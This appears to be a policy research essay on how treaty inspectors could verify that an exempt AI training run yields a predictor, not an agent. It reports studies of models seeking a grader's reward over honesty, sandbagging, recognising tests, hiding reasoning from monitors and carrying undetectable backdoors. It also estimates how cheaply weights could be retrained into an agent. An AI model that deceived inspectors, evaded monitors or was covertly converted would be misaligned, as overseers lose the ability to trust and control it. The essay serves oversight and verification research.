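Reruns and hardware certificates can show which program trained the model, but inspectors still have to read that program and find out why the developer chose the training data. They cannot do this without seeing things the developer wants to keep secret. Under a treaty, some of these inspectors would work for a rival government.

### From the filed code to the final fingerprint

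*Article IV*, which covers training in the treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, contains most of the powers inspectors would need. The example run is a hundred times larger than the article's limit, so the treaty's Executive Council would first have to approve a carve-out by a two-thirds vote. The treaty's agency would then supervise the run.

The inspection starts with the developer handing over all of its code. Reviewers trace every route by which data reaches the loss function, compare the training method with the list of approved techniques, and read the scripts that start other jobs on the cluster. They then build the program themselves from the code they reviewed and record its hash, so they can later check whether the cluster is running the same version.

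The agency then decides whether to approve the run. It should approve an exempt run in writing before training starts, in a document that contains the program's hash, the commitment to the dataset, the settings and the permitted changes. Most later disputes would then be about whether a hash or commitment matches the one in the document.

*Article IV* also requires supervised access to all the data, with a log of who opened what and protection against copying. The agency can refuse the run if it doesn't get enough access. Nobody could read the whole dataset, which would take one person about a million years at 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day. Full access is still valuable because inspectors can pick any passage without warning and run their own searches.

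The article lets the agency monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, but leaves the details to an annex that nobody has written. The annex should provide for unannounced visits. Suppose inspectors arrive at 12 random moments during the 146 days. If the developer used the whole cluster for the scaled-up R1 effort, the forbidden work would take 60 hours, and the inspectors would have only a 19% chance of arriving during it. If the developer used 600 chips for 83 days, at least one visit would almost certainly fall in that period. Inspectors who then checked what 100 random chips were running would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 600. Visits therefore work best against slow, small violations, which power meters tend to miss. The operator could still stop the hidden job while the inspectors were at the gate, so they would also need the chips' logs from the previous hours.

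Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gives another reason to inspect during training. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as OpenAI's agents attacking the company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause. That wording fits an exempt run poorly, because everyone expects a very large predictor to be capable. The agency should also be able to order a pause if the run departs from the approved method. A pause would leave 480,000 chip-hours unused each day, so the rules should set a deadline for the agency's decision.

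When training ends, inspectors hash the final weights on their own device before anyone moves the file. Hashing 600 gigabytes at a gigabyte a second takes ten minutes. The hash must match that of the last checkpoint in the training record. *Article IV* lets the agency ask for the final model, but a hash identifies the model just as well and does not create another copy that someone could steal. The hash identifies only that exact file, so if the developer later rounds the weights to make the model cheaper to run, inspectors will have to watch the conversion and register a second hash.

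### What people know that instruments cannot record

The engineers who prepared the training data know whether a program selected the answers from a model's attempts, even when the files don't show it. Inspectors could interview them separately, ask who requested each file and what happened to any rejected answers, and compare their accounts. Staff records might show a team of reinforcement learning specialists with no declared project. Internal messages might show that a manager chose a checkpoint after seeing how customers reacted to it.

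Private documents have already changed an outside evaluator's conclusions. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, read the unpublished version of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that this version described past cases of worrying behaviour and how Anthropic's monitors had responded. After reading it, METR judged that, compared with what the public evidence suggested, models were more likely to sabotage safety research in two particular ways and the monitoring was weaker.

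The two versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In public, the company said the speedup was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below twofold, but that it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer seeking an exemption would have a similar incentive to describe a borderline case favourably.

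The same treaty draft covers personnel in Article IX, which deals with banned research. It suggests interviewing researchers who have worked on banned topics or now work on related ones, tracking their jobs and whereabouts, and placing auditors permanently in high-risk organisations. Its examples of high risk include projects that are difficult to distinguish from banned research, a description that fits exempt developers well. Tracking could help expose a covert project, because such a project needs specialists and several of them might disappear from their usual employers at once. But it would also mean watching people who have done nothing wrong, and a government could use the information against its critics.

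Inspectors can also ask for signed statements. In its 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR gave the company a checklist to confirm the assumptions behind METR's assessment. If named engineers had to sign a similar list for an exempt run, and faced penalties for lying, each would have a personal reason to object to a false answer.

Whistleblowers could reveal violations that inspectors never thought to ask about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends narrow, non-public channels and says that their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. As a made-up example, suppose 50 people know about a violation and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 64%. With ten people, it falls to 18%. If a government frightens its staff enough to cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance is about 5% even with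 50 people. This is why silence from a state laboratory's staff is weaker evidence of compliance than silence from a company's staff.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

Scher and colleagues admit that verification under the MIRI draft risks leaking sensitive information. Inspectors also become targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March to its accounts for public models, and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near-misses.

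*Article IV* would have the agency keep information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation, and then give every treaty country enough information to judge the case. That is fair to the other countries, but a mistaken accusation could expose an honest developer's methods to all its rivals.

A mutually trusted data centre, a small cluster that both sides can guard and inspect, could limit the exposure. The developer brings checkpoints, code and data to the site, the cluster repeats the chosen training steps, and only the results leave. With 1,000 chips, it could repeat 1,500 single steps of the example run in about five days, or 175 full segments in about seven weeks. Nobody has built such a cluster for this purpose, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists it among what verification still needs. The cluster would be an attractive target because it would hold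 several developers' secrets. Both sides would also have to watch what it ran, since a cluster of that size could be used for forbidden training.

Inspectors could instead work at the developer's site and take nothing away. This is the easiest arrangement to set up, and it suits code review and interviews. It protects large files much better than ideas, because an inspector can remember a new training trick that fits in one sentence. The developer's computers might also not show inspectors the real files, so inspectors need to check what they see against hashes deposited earlier.

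Automated checks would reveal the least. A program that both sides have approved could read the data or repeat a step inside the trusted cluster and return only "pass" or "fail". But inspectors must not be free to choose the tests as they go, because seven yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any whole number from 1 to 128 and so could reveal how many layers the model has. An honest developer also couldn't respond to a "fail" without knowing the reason for it. The two sides would therefore need to agree in advance on the tests and on who may see the details after a failure.

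These methods work best together. Automated checks suit the dataset and the reruns, which are too large for people to read. Human reviewers should read the code on site, and no program can replace the interviews.

### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four questions. Did the developer produce the declared models the way it says it did? Do the models have the required properties? Does the declared work account for all use of the known data centres? Are there any hidden data centres? The paper proposes six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle answer all four. The table's last column applies them to an exempt run.

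| Layer | What it provides | How it can fail | What could still catch the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Logs of each chip's own work | The maker or owner has compromised the chip | Taps and sensors, which measure the chip from outside |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips, to compare with the declared work | The forbidden work stays inside one server | Power sensors and chip logs |
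| Power and other sensors, with reruns | A check that the declared work is real and uses all the computing power | The forbidden job is smaller than the measurement error | A tap that records new weights, or an employee who knows about the job |
| Whistleblowers | Reports of any violation, including hidden sites | Only a few loyal people know | Instruments, which don't depend on loyalty |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | The staff lie well | Logs and messages that contradict them |
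| National intelligence | Intercepts and informants, without the host's permission | A government cannot show others its evidence | An inspection that follows up the tip |

The paper's scope is too narrow for verifying an exemption. It covers work on thousands of chips over several months, but 1,000 chips could turn a copy of the example model into an agent in 50 days. For a violation that small, whistleblowers and intelligence services would probably matter more than any instrument at a declared site. The paper also leaves open whether a technical rule achieves its purpose. All six layers could confirm that a developer followed its approved method even if that method produced an agent.

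### Embedded assessors in 2026

The closest existing practice is voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. 春夏冬 reports that the six members received company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. It normally withholds customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture, which it considers likely to cause harm if leaked and rarely relevant to risk. Inspectors of an exempt run would need the architecture, because they cannot count the operations or repeat a training step without it.

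Under these terms, Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing. It can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand and decides what falls into them, though METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic had wider rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which it could redact anything non-public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative but left the main conclusions about risk. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the missing material, Anthropic refused. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

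OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, and the research groups Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as offering checkpoints, source code and training data as each project needs them. METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including its rollouts, which shows that a company can open the records of a frontier run to outsiders when it wants to.

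Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can prove it independently. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and forbids publication of results about models it uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

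The restrictions on conversation would do the most to weaken inspection of an exempt run. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that the industry has no standards for such work yet. Even so, an engineer who knew about an undeclared training stage could not safely report it to the assessors under these rules.

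| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | What an exempt run needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical access | Broad, but normally without the architecture | Limited to each project | Architecture, all training code and all data |
| Staff | Open conversation encouraged | Apollo may speak freely only to approved employees | Private interviews with anyone, and a confidential channel for reports |
| Redaction | The company decides, within set categories | The company may ask to remove non-public information | Evidence may stay secret, but the verdict may not |
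| Authority | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreement | Law or treaty |

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The last objection is the most serious for an exemption. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot withdraw its examiners' authority.

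The draft SAFE AI Act would give the US government that kind of power by placing its evaluators inside AI companies. In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer and said most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Three runs as long as the example could finish in a row in that time.

Government evaluators may not be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, nominally an independent division, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A rival state would distrust American evaluators whoever they reported to, and would want its own inspectors on site.

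## Testing whether the finished model is a predictor or an agent

Inspectors may have a model but no usable evidence of how its developer trained it. Police might find the weights on an undeclared cluster, or a government might refuse to open its training records. Even if an inspection of the training found no problems, inspectors would want to test the finished model in case the records were incomplete. They could question it, watch it work on a simulated task, examine its internal calculations or train it further. These tests help only if inspectors know what result would distinguish an agent from a predictor.

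### Formal measures of agency

Under one definition, an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

The main example is a mouse standing on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it tries to go left, the chance is 30%. An experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The mouse is an agent if it switches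 to going left, but not if it keeps going right from habit.

An inspector who has only the weights may be unable to use this test to tell an RL-trained model from a predictor, because the difference may lie in the training process. Once training ends, the weights no longer change, so the model cannot learn from new trials. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that a policy learned by RL is generally not an agent by itself, although the policy and its training process together are. They say the same of a thermostat, which would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently for a cooler.

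A language model can still adapt to a change described in its prompt. Inspectors could describe the mouse's world in two ways and see whether the model's answer changes. But an accurate predictor would also change its answer, because it would forecast that the mouse goes to the cheese.

A second approach gives a score instead of a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. They allow for imperfect skill by fitting the level of competence that predicts best. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and a mouse that can see it goes towards it 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms:

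- Average log-probability if the mouse wants cheese: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- Average log-probability if it chooses at random: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- Goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

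A predictor could instead forecast, correctly, that this mouse will go towards the cheese 80% of the time. If nobody acts on the forecast, it cannot affect who gets the cheese, so the predictor scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that this holds for any outcome a system cannot influence. If software moves a toy mouse by drawing at random from the forecast, the combined system scores 0.19. If the software always takes the likelier direction, the score rises to 0.69. The predictor's weights are identical in all three cases, so the score reflects how the software uses the forecast, not whether the model has a goal.

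Inspectors also have to know which goal to look for. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to a class of possible goals, but someone still has to choose the class. Their experiments are also small.

Later tests on language models are designed to separate goals from skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has. On four tasks, most models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed. Those companies use RL, so a middling score doesn't show that a model was trained without it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that still performed well when researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder, but responded to irrelevant cues that resembled goals. These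 tests are useful for comparing known agents, but inspectors need a test that distinguishes an agent from a good simulator of one.

### A possible trace of reinforcement learning

RL may leave a more specific mark. A model trained for a long time with RL might learn to aim for whatever its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) seems to reward, even when its developer wants something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run without safety training.

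They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards completion" | Broke it when the grader "rewards honesty" | Gap |
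|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during RL, though not equally in all of them. Results changed comparatively little when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, which suggests that RL did not simply make the models more responsive to documents of any kind. In a separate experiment on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, training the model to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

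An inspector with a copy of the weights could run the same comparison. A gap like the late checkpoint's would be hard to reconcile with a developer's declaration that it used only a predictive objective. However, a model given a short, hidden RL stage might look more like the early checkpoint. Inspectors would need results from models known to have had no RL to judge whether a 16-point gap is unusual. The test also changes the behavior it measures. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break promises less often than before, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew the model's attention to honesty.

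A large gap also doesn't prove that the developer used RL. A predictor trained on many transcripts of reward-seeking agents might forecast that an AI in this position would write code to please its grader, and so produce that code. Inspectors could not tell from the result alone whether the developer had used RL or had trained on the output of a model that someone else had trained with RL. If the exemption forbids both, the finding would justify opening the records.

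### Models that recognise the test

Højmark and colleagues used training to change the models' beliefs because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one of their hand-picked examples, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. In another, the model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. A model can therefore give an honest-looking answer to win the grader's approval, which is the habit the test is meant to detect.

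Altering the model's internals may not avoid the problem. Researchers at LawZero added noise to models' activations (the numbers passed between layers), or blanked out some of the activations, while the models processed a chosen sentence. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to tell that it is in training. That would take more than answering a question about a disturbed sentence, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model cannot notice an inspector's tools.

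Inspectors could also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends this as a useful but imperfect safeguard and warns that it may be fragile. The written reasoning can be incomplete. The o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so they must sometimes have taken such actions without discussing the grader.

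In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties this safeguard depends on were declining. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only under explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. It also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

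A model can recognise a test without being an agent. Web text contains many descriptions of AI evaluations, so a good predictor should be able to identify another one. An ordinary language model might then continue the text the way such descriptions usually go, and its answers could misrepresent its behaviour elsewhere even without any intent to deceive.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can measure how well auditors find hidden behaviour by planting it themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a particular country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained it further not to confess. The auditor, another AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation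 counted as a success if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave human auditors a harder problem. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other team had to identify the underperforming models without flagging the other three.

| Audit | What the auditor could use | Result |
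|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | Ordinary conversation | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts |
| AuditBench | Conversation and the best prompting tool | 58.0% |
| AuditBench | Conversation and a tool that adjusts activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Sandbagging game | Prompts, transcripts and internal activations, for 160 person-hours | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Sandbagging game | Further training of the models as well, for another 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

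In AuditBench, more access did not reliably help. Tools that read or changed the model's internals did worse overall than the best tools that only sent it text. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence that the auditor failed to use. Success also depended on the behaviour. In ordinary conversation, the auditor found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when the study appeared. A stronger auditor would probably do better, though a stronger target might also hide more.

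In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the human auditors wrongly accused all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were underperforming. Inspectors who made the same mistakes under a treaty would have accused three honest developers, although five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate an error rate.

Even the better scores may overstate how well these tools work. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines. They kept the strength of each quirk roughly equal and varied only how they trained it in. The same tools gave very different results depending on the training method, and often did worse when the training was more realistic. A success rate measured on planted behaviour may therefore be a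 poor guide to how well the tools would find goals that a model picked up during ordinary training, or that a determined government put there.

Finding a plan inside the network would not settle the question either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also used probes, which are simple programs trained to read information from activations, to look for goal-related information before and after the agent reasoned. But a model that predicts a chess player's next move well has to represent what the player is trying to do, and Decision Transformer found shortest paths although its training was purely predictive. An inspector would have to show that a goal represented inside the model steers the model's own answers and is not just a goal it attributes to someone else, and no established test appears to do this for large models.

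### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools could improve on these results, but cryptography limits what testing can achieve. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret signal. An exempt model with a backdoor could give honest forecasts to every inspector and produce an agent's plans for anyone who could supply the signal.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it.

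The first result applies to any classifier, but only when the inspector can do no more than submit inputs and read the answers. Without the key, the inspector cannot feasibly compute even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, and hardware attestation relies on a similar assumption.

The second result is much stronger. No efficient test can tell whether a model has a backdoor, even if inspectors can examine the complete model and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple kinds of network, not for transformers, and they assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. Their proofs still show that reading the weights is not guaranteed to reveal a backdoor, even with unlimited access and good tools. Further training may not remove a backdoor either, since the kind in the first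 result can survive it.

In the second result, the dishonest developer runs the declared algorithm on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers. An inspector with a training record can prevent this by supplying those numbers. For the example run, the regulator should therefore choose the random seed for the initial weights, or create it by combining a number of its own with one from the developer, rather than just learn which seed the developer used.

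A developer who could no longer tamper with the random numbers or the weights might try to plant a backdoor through the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors whose secret rule affects training only through the labels on the examples. If training can teach the model the rule, the same procedure can teach it to a defender who has as many labelled examples, so the rule cannot be as secret as a cryptographic key. The result gives inspectors some help in reconstructing the rule, but they would first need examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. They might not even know that the backdoor exists, and the result does not show how to detect it.

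### LawZero's argument from the training process

Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that the right kind of training will rarely produce a dangerous predictor, so they avoid relying on tests of the finished model.

They begin by choosing a harmful event H, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. The Predictor works behind a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the Predictor itself estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of H too much. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it would still raise the odds of H by more than a chosen threshold, compared with never answering at all. They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. Their theorem is:

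chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Before training, when predictors' weights are random, some share of the predictors in each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these shares, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply the share in any band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

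The proof is that no band can have a dangerous share above C_bad × R_shell after training, so the average over all the bands can't exceed it either. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is only algebra once one accepts the limit on C_bad. The argument therefore depends on whether C_bad and R_shell are both small.

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm requires it to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this as an illustration and do not assume independence in the theorem.

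It is hard to believe that a neural network's errors are independent, because a single flaw can affect many answers. If 1% of the predictors in a band underrated one form of manipulation, and that flaw caused all 10,000 errors, R_shell would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues argue that errors across many answers would raise the loss, and that few of the narrower patterns of error would support the same harmful plan. This is plausible, but they have not yet established it for any specific scenario.

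Their argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariance, under which training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

| What the argument needs | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| No training signal based on the effects of answers | Largely checkable from the code and the training record |
| Enough training on questions about harm | Checkable, by counting such questions in the record |
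| Software around the Predictor that follows explicit, audited rules | Checkable by reading the code, at declared sites |
| Data and prior assumptions that nobody has skewed | Partly checkable, by tracing sources |
| A guardrail that would be adequate if the Predictor were perfectly honest | Needs a separate study for each harm and each use |
| Small R_shell and C_bad | An inspector could refute this but not confirm it |

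To test the last assumption, Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones at similar levels of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would only put an upper limit on how common they are. If inspectors trained 30 small predictors and all were safe, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 10%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, they would need about three million safe results, and would have to recognise every dangerous predictor. Small models might also behave differently from one the size of the example model.

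The theorem would not cover the example run anyway, because it assumes that the training target is the Bayesian posterior. The example run trains on ordinary text, so at best the model would accurately imitate the people and agents who wrote that text. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, even for LawZero's own design.

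### How much a result should count

Suppose again that 2% of exempt developers cheat and that a test wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, but that it catches 58% of the hidden agents, which was AuditBench's best rate. If a model fails, the chance that it is an agent rises from 2% to 19%. If it passes, the chance falls only to 0.9%. If the test wrongly flagged 50% of the honest developers instead, a failure would raise the chance only to 2.3%.

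A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate, and some failures are stronger reasons than others. If a model pursues a grader's approval against its developer's wishes, inspectors have a specific claim to check against the training record. A high score for goal-directedness is much less informative, since an accurate simulator of agents could also earn one. The regulator can suspend the exemption while inspectors investigate, but should not treat the failure as proof that the developer lied.

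A pass is weak evidence because the model may have recognised the test, the auditors may have looked for the wrong goal, or the model may have a backdoor. Some passes also depend on the model lacking an ability. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because tests showed that it had too little stealth or awareness of its situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) found that this evidence did not support such a broad conclusion. It cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers, as an example of severe harm without concealment.

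Barrett and colleagues also object that developers are working to improve many of the abilities whose absence the argument relies on. The problem is worse for an exempt run because its purpose is to produce a very capable predictor. Such a model should understand deception and its own situation well enough to forecast them, and asking the developer to keep it ignorant of these things would defeat the purpose of the exemption. The regulator should limit each pass to the exact weights and software that inspectors tested, and require new tests for the next model in the series.

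## Preventing the model from being retrained into an agent

Inspectors can test only the weights they are given, and anyone who holds a copy can change those weights afterwards. The developer of the example run may have followed every rule and still have completed most of the training needed to make an agent. Over the run's 70 million chip-hours, the model learned how software behaves, how people respond to requests and what usually follows from an action. Training it to use that knowledge to choose actions takes far less computing power.

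### How little further training an agent needs

In mathematics, reinforcement learning (RL) seems to draw mostly on what a base model can already do. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained by RL. The two preferred different tokens at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the RL version's choice was almost always among the base model's five most likely. When Akgül and colleagues let the base model write and replaced only those tokens with the RL version's choices, the accuracy matched the RL version's exactly. They then trained base models on a few hundred of the models' own attempts at a few dozen problems. This took minutes on one chip and matched or beat full RL on maths tests. They call the method RL-free, though it still involves scoring the model's own answers.

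Those experiments covered only mathematics and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and being able to solve equations does not make a model an agent. Developers commonly make agents by training models on transcripts of another agent at work. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, on only 78 transcripts averaging 42,400 tokens each. Its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the example model on that much text once would take about 16 minutes on 16 chips.

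The headline figure exaggerates how much 78 transcripts can do. GLM-4.5's developer had already trained it for agentic tasks, and the model's average score on the paper's seven other tests rose only from about 42% to 46%. The choice of transcripts also mattered a great deal. Using 260 transcripts from another collection lowered the AgencyBench score to 29.2%.

Better evidence comes from work with thousands of transcripts. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, trained a coding agent with 32 billion parameters without any RL. Producing the transcripts and training on them took 40 chip-days and cost $2,000. They estimate that reaching the same performance by RL would cost 26 times as much. The agent solved up to 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) lists another agent of the same size that reached 62.4% with supervised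 training alone. Shen and colleagues also found that strictly checking whether each transcript solved its task made little difference to the result. They have published 200,000 transcripts, so someone converting a predictor might not need to make any.

A test by Yandex, a Russian company, is closer to the case of an exempt model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a base model whose pretraining ended with a stage on worked reasoning and agents' transcripts. Yandex gave the same short supervised training to a checkpoint from before that stage and one from after it. The earlier checkpoint then solved 31.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and the later one solved 54.2%. Keeping agents' transcripts out of an exempt model's training would therefore probably make it harder to retrain the model into an agent, but the earlier checkpoint still became a moderately capable coding agent.

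A predictor like LawZero's might be harder to convert into an agent than a model trained on ordinary web text. Bengio and colleagues want it to treat most text as a record of what somebody claimed and to answer with a probability, so someone converting it would have to teach it to write out actions as well as choose them. But the design's Explainer already writes statements in ordinary language, which might make this easier. There is no working version, so nobody has run conversion experiments.

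Shen and colleagues note that an agent trained to imitate transcripts is largely limited by the ability of the agent that wrote them. Someone with a very capable predictor but transcripts from weaker agents might need RL to bring out the rest of the predictor's ability. The transcripts would still be a useful start. In experiments with chemistry tools, *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) found that a base model was slow to learn the format for calling tools through RL, and that a short supervised warm-up helped at least as much as RL alone.

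*Glasseek* (2026) reports that, for a search agent with 9 billion parameters, the supervised stage took about 240 chip-hours and the RL stage took 1,536. If compute grew in proportion to the number of parameters, and the chips were comparable to H100s, the example model would need about 8,000 chip-hours for the first stage and 51,000 for the second. On 16 chips, the first stage would take three weeks and the second more than four months. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete both in under three days.

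Retraining a model into an agent can also fail. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on agents' transcripts alone made a model less reliable in its interactions, and concludes that developers need to include general examples too. But when each attempt is cheap, a developer who fails can simply try again.

### One day on 16 chips

Suppose someone has the example model's weights and 10,000 transcripts of 30,000 tokens each. One pass through the transcripts would require:

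- Tokens: 10,000 × 30,000 = 3 × 10^8
- Computing: 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^8) = 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP
- Speed of 16 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation: 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP a second
- Time: about 85,000 seconds, or just under 24 hours

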